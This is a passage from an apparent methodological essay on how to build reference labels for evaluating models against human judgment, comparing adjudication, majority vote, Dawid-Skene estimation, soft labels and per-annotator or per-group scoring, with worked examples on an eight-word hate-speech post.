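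Expert adjudication gives the final decision to someone presumed to know more than the annotators. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a typical version of this procedure, applied to questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. Two annotators answer each question independently, and if they agree, their answer becomes the reference. If they disagree, a senior haematologist chooses one of their answers or gives a new one. If only one of them answers, the haematologist verifies that answer before accepting it. The procedure excludes questions that neither can answer. The researchers also recorded why annotators had disagreed, and one category was for questions with more than one defensible interpretation. Even for those questions, the haematologist's answer served as the reference.

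Other teams also use the disagreements to improve the rules. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settles each disputed item, and persistent disputes lead to changes in the labelling protocol. The procedure allows for "reasonable pluralism", meaning that experts sometimes disagree at a deep level, but it still uses a majority vote if the group can't decide.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, expect adjudicated labels to be closer to the truth than independent ones. In their study, two people recorded what research papers disclosed about their annotators, discussed their differences, and called in a third person if they couldn't agree. The expectation is reasonable for that material, since a second look can usually settle whether a paper states what its annotators earned. Their wider audit used a language model to extract details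 of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported training for only 18.7% of the tasks and released guidelines for 34.1%. Some training may have gone unreported, but readers often can't tell whether annotators disagreed because the question was hard or because nobody had prepared them for it.

Adjudicators usually see only the items that annotators disagreed on, so a mistake that everyone made stays in the reference. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found many such mistakes in people's checks of chatbots' answers to medical questions. They divided the answers into sections and had at least two people check each of the 1,741 sections that made a claim. The checkers agreed on 1,339 of these and labeled all but six of them free of error. The researchers also had GPT-5 look for errors. According to the unanimous labels, only 2% of the sections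 it flagged contained an error, which would make it useless if those labels were correct.

Cecil and Freedman then sent the disputed sections to medical experts, including those that only GPT-5 had flagged. Against the revised reference, the same GPT-5 judgments had a precision of 90%. Some of that rise may come from the procedure. The experts read GPT-5's comments before giving their final verdict, so a persuasive but wrong comment could have swayed them. They also sometimes counted faults, such as missing information, that the first checkers' instructions didn't cover. But the experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, before they had read any comments, so unanimity among the first checkers was not good evidence that a section was correct.

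The experts' judgments weren't repeatable either. When two of them judged the same section, they agreed that it contained an error in 90 cases, agreed that it didn't in 2, and disagreed in 22. That is 81% agreement but an alpha of only 0.05, because nearly all their answers were "error". One expert's verdict therefore doesn't meet the standard of repeatability that motivates the search for a single reference.

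Adjudication also requires researchers to know who the experts are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They were concerned with mistakes in patients' records, but the method works for any set of labels in which the same people have judged many items:

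1. Give each item a provisional true label, such as the majority's choice.
2. Treat those labels as true, and work out how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular label is true.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each possible label by its new probability, until the figures settle.

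*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of step 3 in which the majority's label loses. Annotators 1 and 2 choose label 1, and annotator 3 chooses label 2.

| | If label 1 is true | If label 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that annotator 1 chooses label 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that annotator 2 chooses label 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
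| Chance that annotator 3 chooses label 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of label 1 is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, even though two of the three annotators chose it. The probability is low because label 1 is rare and annotators 1 and 2 often choose it by mistake. The method can also learn from people who are consistently wrong. Someone who always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is always right, provided that most of the other annotators are better than that.

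Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to 45 words with several dictionary senses. Up to 25 crowd workers chose the sense of each word in about 1,000 sentences. For the verb "ask", trained annotators had reached an alpha of only 0.20, but the method used the crowd workers' labels to assign one sense a probability of at least 0.99 in 83% of the sentences. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that high agreement isn't necessary for good labels.

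But those probabilities depend on the assumptions that each sentence has one true sense and that annotators' mistakes are independent once that sense is fixed. Multiplying 25 people's error rates soon produces a probability close to 0 or 1, and that probability will be too extreme if many of them misread the sentence in the same way.

The assumption of one true sense can fail too. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the trained annotators chose the sense of meeting a want or need, while the crowd workers most often chose satisfying a condition or restriction. The next version of the dictionary dropped the crowd workers' sense. The two groups may well have understood the sentences the same way and differed only over two overlapping definitions. The method cannot represent that possibility because it treats every disagreement as somebody's error.

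### What the majority makes of the eight-word post

In the eight-word post, A and B both marked words 2 and 3, and no other word has more than one vote, so the majority reference is words 2 and 3. The token-F1 scores are as follows.

| | Words marked or displayed | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| Model Z | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.67 |
| Model Y | 6, 7 | 0 |
| Annotator A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 |
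| Annotator B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 |
| Annotator C | 6, 7 | 0 |

Model X scores higher than Model Y and all three humans, because only X marked exactly words 2 and 3. Model Y gives the same reason as annotator C and scores zero. If disagreement is error, this result is right, because C made a mistake and Y made the same one.

The vote alone can't show that C was mistaken. Suppose Dawid and Skene's method estimates, from many other posts, that C marks 95% of the words that matter and 2% of those that don't, while A and B each mark 50% of the words that matter and 20% of those that don't. If a third of all words matter, the probability of mattering here is 0.90 for words 6 and 7 but only 0.14 for words 2 and 3. The reference becomes words 6 and 7, so Model Y scores 1.00 and Model X scores 0. Both methods assume that there is one right answer, but the choice between them determines which model scores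 higher on this post. Over thousands of posts, such reversals might cancel out and leave the overall ranking of the models unchanged.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Voting has a deeper problem when judgments depend on each other. Suppose a guideline defines a post as hateful if it attacks a group and the writer means it seriously, and three annotators judge a new post.

| | Attacks a group? | Meant seriously? | Hateful? |
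|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator applies the definition correctly, but by majority vote they accept both reasons for calling the post hateful and deny that it is hateful. A model that copied the majority on all three questions would get a perfect score for reasoning that no competent person would endorse.

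Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it also arises outside majority voting. They consider procedures that turn individual judgments on connected questions into collective ones. They require a procedure to work for every combination of judgments in which each person is consistent, count everyone equally, and treat every question alike, so that the verdict on each depends only on how people judged that question. No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee collective judgments that answer every question, contain no contradiction, and include whatever follows from them.

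The example proves this for three annotators. "It attacks a group", "it is meant seriously" and "it is not hateful" each have two supporters, so a procedure that counts people equally and treats questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, because a serious attack on a group is hateful by definition. Rejecting them is also a contradiction, because it implies that the post is hateful but doesn't attack a group.

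This is compatible with there being one right answer. The truth about the post is consistent, so the majority must be wrong about at least one of the three questions. The theorem undermines voting on each question as a way to find the truth. Dawid and Skene's method has the same problem if researchers apply it to each question separately, because it gives the same verdicts as a majority vote when annotators are equally reliable and "yes" and "no" are equally common.

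One way out is to vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. Majorities agree that the post attacks a group and that it is meant seriously, so it is labelled hateful. This reference is consistent and includes reasons that a model's reasons can be compared with, but two of the three annotators reject its conclusion. Voting this way can even produce a conclusion that nobody supports. List and Pettit describe workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each worker doubts a different one of the three reasons for the plan, so every reason wins a majority although no worker supports the plan.

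The same thing can happen when researchers take a majority vote on each step in a chain of reasoning. If three annotators each reject a different step in a three-step solution, every step passes by two votes to one. The reference then records the solution as correct, even though every annotator found an error in it. A rule that gives priority to reasons also requires agreement on which judgments are the reasons. One annotator may decide that a post is hateful by first considering whether it is an attack, while another may judge it hateful at once and only then look for what makes it so.

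Researchers can instead take a majority vote only on the conclusion. Two of the annotators said the post is not hateful, so that becomes the reference, but it contains no reasons. That may be enough for a moderation filter, but it can't be used to evaluate a model's reasoning. Keeping only the reasons of the annotators in the majority doesn't help, because they disagree on both questions. B thinks the post is an attack but not serious, and C thinks it is serious but not an attack.

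List and Pettit discuss other escapes that correspond to what annotation teams already do. A group can give one person the authority to decide, as researchers do when they appoint an adjudicator. The judgments will then be consistent if that person's are, but a different adjudicator might have given different ones. A group can also accept only what nearly everyone accepts. With three connected questions, a safe threshold is more than two-thirds, which for three annotators means all of them. A, B and C aren't unanimous about anything, so the post would drop out of the dataset, much as disputed solutions dropped out of ProcessBench.

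Finally, annotators can talk until their views are close enough for the majority's answers to be consistent. If B became convinced that the post was serious, B would also call it hateful, and the majority would say yes to all three questions. If C instead came to think that it was a joke, the majority would call it an attack that wasn't serious and therefore wasn't hateful. Either conversation would produce a usable reference, but the two would give opposite answers on whether the post was hateful. Unless the annotators found new evidence about what the writer meant, the result would depend on who was more persuasive.

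## The view that the spread of human judgments is itself the reference

If the same three annotators could reach opposite answers depending on how their conversation went, researchers might do better to skip the conversation and keep all three judgments. Some go further and want models to match how those judgments divide. On this view, if 60% of people would call a post offensive, the right answer is 60/40, and a model that is certain of either label is wrong.

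### Why keep the disagreement

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early version of this case in *Truth Is a Lie*, which, according to Xu and Jurgens, questions whether crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) then examined how people's judgments spread in natural language inference, and Plank (2022) drew this work together in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. The argument is that disagreement recurs, that it carries information about the item, and that a single label discards that information.

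Plank reports that researchers have found irreconcilable disagreement in almost every language and vision task, and that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. This suggests that carelessness doesn't cause most disagreement, because if it did, well-run projects should have very little.

If disagreement carries information about the item, a model that sees only the text should be able to predict where people will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained two small language models on thousands of items with several labels each, then compared the variance they predicted for other items with the variance in the human labels. For the better model, the correlation was 0.55 for hate speech and 0.53 for negative emotions, but only 0.02 for which of two chatbot answers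 is more helpful. The text therefore helps a good deal in predicting disagreement on the first two questions, but hardly at all on the third.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* provides a second test by comparing models trained on annotators' actual splits with models trained on smoothed labels, which reduce certainty by the same amount on every item. Model uncertainty correlated with human uncertainty at 0.64 after training on the actual splits, and at no more than 0.49 after training on smoothed labels. The models evidently learned from the splits which items were ambiguous.

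But people's mistakes can be predictable too. Many people would add successive price cuts of 20% and 30% and get 50%, and a good model could forecast how many. An accurate forecast would show that the question causes the disagreement, but not that both answers are defensible. Plank accepts this distinction, using "human label variation" only for plausible differences and counting attention slips as errors. Telling the two apart remains an open problem, so anyone who uses the raw spread as a reference is assuming that it contains few errors.

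The last premise is the easiest to accept. A two-to-one vote and a three-to-zero vote produce the same majority label, so a model's average accuracy can hide where it fails. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happened with ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset with 100 judgments per item. Models of the time were nearly perfect on the items people agreed about and no better than chance on those they didn't. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that training on single labels forces models to express false confidence about ambiguous items.

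These premises are good reasons to keep every judgment, but they don't show that a model should reproduce the judgments in the same proportions. Plank more modestly recommends publishing individual annotators' labels, scoring models against both hard and soft references, and accepting a single label for questions like whether an image contains a bird. Making the spread the standard for human-like reasoning requires the further assumption that a model resembles people only if it reflects all their judgments, each in proportion to the number of people who make it.

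### Measuring the distance from a spread

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If two of three people call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the soft label is 0.67 hateful and 0.33 offensive. A soft rationale records each word's share of the annotators' marks. In the eight-word post, the three annotators made eight marks in total, including two each on words 2 and 3. Dividing each word's marks by that total gives 0.25 for words 2 and 3, 0.125 for words 1, 4, 6 and 7, and 0 for words 5 and 8.

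Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance equals the weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Model X displays words 2 and 3, so each gets a weight of 0.5. That is 0.25 too much on each of these two words and 0.125 too little on each of four others. The differences add up to 1, and the distance is half of that, 0.50.

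Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, compares both distributions with their midpoint, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. Comparing P directly with Q would give an infinite value if a model gave no weight to a word that someone marked. The midpoint always gives such a word some weight, so JSD stays between 0 and 1.

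| | Words marked or displayed | Total variation | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Z | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Annotator A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Annotator B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Model X | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Model Y | 6, 7 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Annotator C | 6, 7 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Program that marks everything | 1 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Model Z wins, whereas Model X won under the majority's reference. Z is the only one of the three models to show both the reason A and B shared and the reason C gave. But the program that marks all eight words ties with Z on both measures, because it puts a little weight on every word that anyone marked. A program that marked only those six words would beat them both, with a total variation of 0.17.

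The tie partly depends on how the marks are converted to shares. C marked fewer words than A or B, so C's marks make up only a quarter of the total. If each annotator's marks count for a third instead, Z's distance falls to 0.22 and the program's rises to 0.28, which puts Z slightly ahead.

Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) looked for better measures in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (MBZUAI, 2026) explains that they borrowed from satellite imaging, where one patch of land can be part water and part road, and let each item belong partly to several labels. Their soft accuracy measures the overlap between the model's shares and the human ones, and their soft F1 adapts the usual F1 in a similar way. They warn that a score based on JSD can be misleadingly high. For example, Model X puts only half its weight where people put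 theirs, yet its 1 − JSD is 0.69.

Kurniawan and colleagues tested which automatic measure best reflects human opinion. They had lawyers compare the outputs of differently trained models on real requests for legal help, ranked the training methods by the lawyers' choices, and checked which measure gave the most similar ranking. A version of soft F1 that pools all the labels did well, and they recommend reporting it. The evidence comes from a single private dataset in which a request can have several labels, so the result may not hold for hate speech. It also doesn't cover highlighted words.

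### Do soft references produce better models?

Kurniawan and colleagues also compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Two simple methods usually did best, training on the soft labels and training on each annotator's label as a separate example. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato and colleagues studied reasons as well as labels, and concluded that softer references generally improve both a model's labels and the words it shows as its reasons.

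Muscato and colleagues used two small models from the BERT family, one for the English posts of HateXplain and one for the Portuguese comments of HateBRXplain. Each model learned from the human highlights by one of two existing methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first teaches a model to predict the human highlights when some of them are hidden, and then to label posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA) teaches both tasks together by penalising wrong labels and any gap between the human highlights and the model's attention, the weights it places on different words. These weights then serve as the model's displayed reasons, although they acknowledge that the weights may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

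Muscato and colleagues trained models on different versions of the annotations. The hard version used the majority's label and the words that the majority marked, while the soft version used the share of annotators who chose each label and marked each word. Intermediate versions kept the majority's label but used either every word that anyone had marked or a random sample of words. The researchers scored each model on its labels, how well the words it displayed matched those people marked, its faithfulness, and how concentrated its attention was.

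The table below compares hard and soft training on three of these scores. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a model ranks the words people marked above those they didn't. Where there were several soft versions, the table shows the one with the highest token-F1.

| | Training | JSD from human labels (lower is better) | Token-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, SRA | Hard | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
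| | Soft | 0.120 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| English, MRP | Hard | 0.125 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| | Soft | 0.139 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| Portuguese, SRA | Hard | 0.061 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| | Soft | 0.048 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| Portuguese, MRP | Hard | 0.056 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| | Soft | 0.066 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

Only SRA in English supports the claim on all three. In Portuguese, the hard version of SRA matched people's words better than any other model on every measure. The gap was largest on the IOU-based score, at 0.716 to 0.429. With MRP, soft training left the model further from the human spread of labels in both languages, though it should bring the model closer.

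The conclusion that softer is better also counts the intermediate versions as soft. The highest IOU-based score in English, 0.557, came from a model trained on randomly sampled words, which is hard to attribute to a better record of disagreement. The Portuguese dataset has only two annotators, so a word's share can only be 0, one half or 1, which left little spread for a model to learn from.

The faithfulness results were also mixed. The hard versions tended to do well on the usual removal tests, but the soft and intermediate versions more often matched or beat them on tests that fade words in proportion to their weight.

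Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, because Muscato and colleagues ran each setup with one fixed random seed. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) retrained a classifier of medieval handwriting on soft labels with different seeds and found that its accuracy varied by 5.3 percentage points. It concluded that a single run can't establish differences below about 5 points. That threshold may not apply to hate speech, but the English gain in token-F1 is only 3 points. The Portuguese gap of 29 points on the IOU-based score is much less likely to be due to chance.

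The significance tests in *Disagreeing Rationales* don't settle the matter either, because they compare hard and soft metrics rather than hard and soft training. For instance, they compare each model's ordinary accuracy with its soft accuracy. The tests cover about ten setups. None of the differences was significant in English, but four of the six were significant in Portuguese.

The appendix's formula for soft accuracy can also give a model that matches the human split a lower score than one that ignores the minority. It multiplies the model's share for each label by the human share and adds the results. If people split 0.67 to 0.33, a model that predicts exactly that split scores 0.56, while one that puts everything on the majority's label scores 0.67. Overlap, as Kurniawan and colleagues use it, would give the first model 1 and the second 0.67. The published soft accuracy scores may come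 from a different formula, since the appendix also defines the IOU-based score so that it is identical to token-F1, yet the reported values for those two measures differ widely.

Muscato and colleagues illustrate the benefits with a post that insults supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it offensive. The hard model predicted hate speech and highlighted exactly the six words that the first annotator had marked. The soft model highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked, which captures more of the variety in people's reasons. But it gave "offensive", the label only one annotator had chosen, a probability of 0.7.

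Other studies suggest a narrower benefit. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), hard training gave the best F1, 0.616 against 0.607 for the best soft version, but the soft version came much closer to the human shares. In the handwriting study, soft training reduced the distance between the model's distribution and an expert's from 0.29 to about 0.2 for a script's regional style, but there was no evidence of a difference for the other feature. Training on soft labels probably helps a model match a spread of labels, but the evidence that it gives a model more human reasons comes from a single run of one method in one language.

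### Predicting how people will split

Most people now use large language models without training them on annotators' votes, so a model's ability to predict disagreement from a prompt matters more in practice. Ni and colleagues suspected that a common way of teaching models to reason might weaken this ability. Developers reward the model for answers that a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and coding, where there is one right answer.

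Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, which had learned to reason in this way, with chat models built on the same foundations but tuned to human preferences. The chat models either answered directly or reasoned first. Five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of getting a prediction brought the total to 60 setups. The models judged hate speech, emotions, and preferences between chatbot answers. They either stated what share of annotators would say yes or answered ten times so that the researchers could count the yeses. Stated shares were nearly always closer to the human shares, so the main results use those.

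The hardest test used items on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. On these items, the models trained on verifiable answers did better than their chat counterparts in only 18% of the 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they predicted the human share more accurately in 62% of comparisons, but were better at telling which items people would dispute in only 40%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

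Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since chat models usually did better when they reasoned first. When the prompt contained no examples, the R1 models were on average further from people's judgments than the chat models that reasoned first on all five datasets. On four of the five, though, they were closer than the chat models that answered directly. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which the full-size R1 and its chat counterpart diverged. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model's reasoning discussed how people from different backgrounds might react.

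None of these models did well on the disputed items. Every human share there lies between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered "half" would never be off by more than 0.17. The language models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. Always answering "half" would be useless for finding the disputed items, so Ni and colleagues measured that ability separately.

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, but they are not necessarily better at predicting disagreement. In this study, larger models improved more at predicting the majority's label than at predicting how people would split when they were strongly divided. On one dataset of negative emotions, larger models were worse at predicting disagreement.

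### A reference that matches nobody

Model Z is closer to the human spread than any of the three humans is. If the aim is to reason like a human, it seems odd to give the best score to a combination that no human produced.

One reply is that the spread describes a population, so no single person has to match it. No family has 1.8 children, but that average is useful to someone planning schools. Similarly, a moderator may want to know every part of a post that people are likely to object to, and Z identifies those parts better than X or Y does. This is a good defence of Z as a summary of people's reasons, but a weaker one of the claim that Z reasons as they do.

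Some of the difficulty comes from averaging one word at a time, which discards the information about which words each annotator marked together. Suppose half of one group marks words 2 and 3, and the other half marks words 6 and 7. In a second group, half marks words 2 and 6, and the other half marks words 3 and 7. Both groups produce the same soft rationale, although nobody in the first group marked the same pair of words as anybody in the second.

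Researchers could instead treat each annotator's complete set of words as one option. The reference for the eight-word post would give each of the three sets a third of the weight. Model Y matches C's set exactly, so its total variation distance is 0.67. X and Z match nobody's set and score 1, the worst possible score. So even someone who accepts the spread as the reference can rank Z first or tied for last, depending on whether the spread is over words or over whole reasons. Exact matching is too strict, since X is clearly close to A and B, but a measure that gave credit for near matches would also require deciding how near is near enough. A model could also avoid the problem by giving two separate reasons, with more weight on the first, instead of one blend.

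*Instance-Level Costs* also objects that soft metrics test whether a model's distribution matches people's, not whether it leads to good decisions. Suppose 55% of people would remove a post, and one model predicts 45% while another predicts 80%. The first is closer (off by 0.10 rather than 0.25), but a moderator who goes by majority preference and relies on that model would keep a post that most people would remove. A defender of soft references can answer that either decision would displease about half of the people, and that the first model at least shows the moderator that the post is contentious. Still, the platform has to keep or remove the post, and the soft score doesn't measure how good that decision is.

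### How many annotators a spread needs

The spread of judgments is also hard to measure with the three or so annotators that most datasets have. If the true share of people who would call a post offensive is p, the standard error of the share among n randomly chosen annotators is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a post that divides people evenly, that is 0.29 with three annotators, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. All three annotators will agree on such a post a quarter of the time. A model that correctly predicted a share of 0.5 would appear wrong by an average of 0.25 with three annotators, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred.

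Much of this noise averages out when researchers compare two models over thousands of items, because both are scored against the same flawed reference. With a fixed budget, researchers can collect a few judgments on many items or many judgments on a few items. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* compares this to choosing between asking 1,000 people to try one meal each at a restaurant and asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Most researchers have settled for one to five annotators per item.

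*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that on five datasets, adding annotators usually made comparisons more reliable than adding items did. About 1,000 judgments could be enough if each item had more than ten. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found cases where collecting as many as 100 ratings per item was the better use of a fixed budget.

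Both studies treated judgments on different items as independent, though a strict annotator affects every item they label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by resampling items and annotators from real datasets. They built two artificial models, one that gave answers drawn from the human annotators and one that did the same but with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then found the smallest budget at which a significance test could detect that the first model was better, and the number of judgments per item that worked best at that budget.

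| | Score: agreement with the majority's label | Score: match with the human spread |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 5,000 judgments, 40 per item | 1,000 judgments, 100 per item |
| Offensiveness, with annotators from 21 countries | 10,000 judgments, 100 per item | 1,000 judgments, 60 per item |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 judgments, 1 per item | 1,000 judgments, 10 per item |

The figures for offensiveness don't include the correction for annotators who label many items, so they are probably too low. On the chatbot conversations, the correction raised the best number of judgments per item from 40 to 100 when the goal was to match the spread.

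Scoring against the spread needed fewer judgments in total on all three datasets, which is a practical argument for soft references. But 1,000 judgments at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. That was enough to detect a model whose answers were randomly altered throughout. Real models often differ on particular kinds of items, such as sarcasm or medical advice, and ten conversations could easily include no such items.

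The number of annotators needed also depends on what researchers want to measure. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that about 20 annotators were enough to estimate how polarised they were about an item, and that more added little. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, can work with few judgments per item but then needs more items.

All of this work concerns labels. Soft rationales require estimating the share of annotators who highlighted each word, and HateXplain has highlights from only two or three people per post. A reference distribution over whole rationales would need even more annotators, because a post has far more possible sets of highlighted words than labels.

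Adding annotators improves the estimate only for the group they come from. *Whose Gold?* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report which pool of annotators supplied the reference and keep each person's labels. Two of the four datasets it examined had discarded the annotators' identities. Without those identities, an even split on a post could mean that everyone found it a close call, or that half the pool was sure it was offensive and the other half was sure it wasn't.

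## The view that each person or group sets its own standard

Even when annotators split evenly on every post, each person's answers can follow a clear pattern. For example, annotator D might call posts offensive if they contain slurs, and annotator E if they contain threats.

| | A post with a slur | A post with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| D | Offensive | Not offensive |
| E | Not offensive | Offensive |
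| Soft reference | 50/50 | 50/50 |

The soft reference would be the same if D were strict and called both posts offensive, while E was lenient and called neither offensive. In either case, a model that predicts an even split on both posts matches the spread of votes exactly, without having learned what D or E objects to. Pooling the votes on each post loses that information because it discards which judgments came from the same person.

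Some researchers therefore treat each person, or each group of people who judge alike, as a separate standard. On this view, no model reasons like humans in general. A model may reason like D or like E, and anyone who claims that it reasons like a human should specify which human.

### The perspectivist case

Perspectivism is the wider movement to keep and use annotators' differing judgments. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivists consult several people but may still merge their answers into one label, including by holding a meeting. Strong perspectivists keep the separate judgments throughout training or evaluation. Using soft references counts as strong perspectivism under this definition. Linking each person's judgments across items goes further,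 and only this linking reveals the difference between D and E.

Basile and colleagues argue that a majority vote makes the opinion of the largest group look like objective advice. Keeping the judgments separate preserves minority views, including those of people who would stay quiet in a group discussion.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, add that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". In statistics, annotators are biased if their labels are far from the average. In everyday speech, biased people are prejudiced. Someone from the community that a post attacks may label it differently from other annotators because they know more about it. Their label is biased only in the statistical sense, and any prejudice may be in the other annotators' labels.

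Fleisig and colleagues also observe that perspectivist papers still mostly score models against majority labels. They think this is because a model usually gives everyone the same output, and researchers have few ways to judge a single output other than comparing it with a single label.

### One output and several standards

One way is to score the model against each person separately. If M_i is the set of words the model displays for item i, and R_pi is the set that person p marked, then the model's score with p over n items is

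S_p = (1/n) Σ F1(M_i, R_pi)

Researchers can then report the mean of these scores, the lowest score (that of the worst-served person), or the gap between the highest and lowest. They can do the same for groups. The results for the eight-word post are as follows.

| | Mean | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Z (2, 3, 6, 7) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Model X (2, 3) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Program that marks everything | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
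| Model Y (6, 7) | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

Model Z does best on all three measures. X comes second on the mean, but the program that marks every word beats it on the worst case. Developers who care only about the worst case can therefore improve a model's result by making it mark more words.

Over many posts, the result depends on whether researchers find the worst score before or after averaging. Suppose a model matches A perfectly and C not at all on one post, and does the reverse on the next. The worst score on each post is 0, so the average of the worst scores is also 0. But if researchers average each person's scores first, A and C both get 0.50, so the worst score is 0.50. Researchers can average each person's scores only if they know which annotator marked which posts.

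Z still shows a combination of words that no annotator chose. Someone who holds this view can answer that the compromise comes from requiring one output for everybody. A model that could judge as a particular person might mark words 1, 2 and 3 when judging as A, and words 6 and 7 when judging as C. It could then score 1.00 with every annotator, which no single set of words can do.

### Six groups and sixteen models

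In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen and colleagues compared models' reasons with those of six groups of people, defined by two age bands (35 and under, 38 and over) and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). The items were 480 sentences from customer reviews, 263 sentences from film reviews and 500 common-sense questions. One person from each group judged each item, which produced 7,458 annotations. The 744 annotators whose work they analysed each judged about ten items.

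The researchers compared reasons only on the 522 items (42%) where all six people had chosen the same label. This ensured that different reasons weren't simply the result of different labels, but it excluded the items that divided the groups most. Even on the remaining items, the reasons White annotators highlighted were on average the most similar to other people's, while those of young Black annotators were less similar, especially on the two sentiment datasets.

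Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 models from BERT and related, now-obsolete families, and used two methods to extract the words each model relied on. One follows the model's attention through its layers, and the other traces a prediction back to the words that contributed to it. With the second method, the average gap in token-F1 between a model's best-served and worst-served groups was 0.054, compared with an overall average of 0.29.

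On the sentiment data, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on the film reviews. On the common-sense questions, they matched all groups about equally well. A model that matched a group's labels well didn't necessarily match its reasons well. Larger models predicted labels better, but in most comparisons their reasons were further from people's, and the gaps between groups were no smaller.

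Chance could account for much of the 0.054 gap. Suppose that token-F1 on a single item varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the models serve all six groups equally well. The three sets average 174 items, so each group's score would have a standard error of 0.2/√174, or about 0.015. The highest and lowest of six such scores typically differ by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.04. The 16 models don't provide 16 independent checks, because the researchers compared them all with the same people's highlights. Older annotators had the higher score in five of the six comparisons by age, but six coin tosses give at least five heads 11% of the time.

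Chance overlap also raises token-F1, and raises it more for groups that marked more words, because each model selected a matching share. If one group marked 35% of the words and another marked 30%, chance alone would make the first group's score about 0.05 higher.

If the differences are real, the models may have learned to pick the words that most people would pick. They would then match white annotators best because those annotators' highlights were the most typical. On the view that each group sets its own standard, this explanation wouldn't excuse the gap.

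The gap can also be a misleading measure of fairness. Jakobsen and colleagues justify using the gap with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that fairness should serve whoever is worst off. One of their models, a version of MiniLM, had a gap of 0.045 and an average score of 0.27, while another, DistilRoBERTa, had a wider gap of 0.065 but a higher average of 0.36. MiniLM's score for its worst-served group can't have been above 0.27, and DistilRoBERTa's must have been at least about 0.29. DistilRoBERTa was therefore better for the worst-off group, despite its wider gap.

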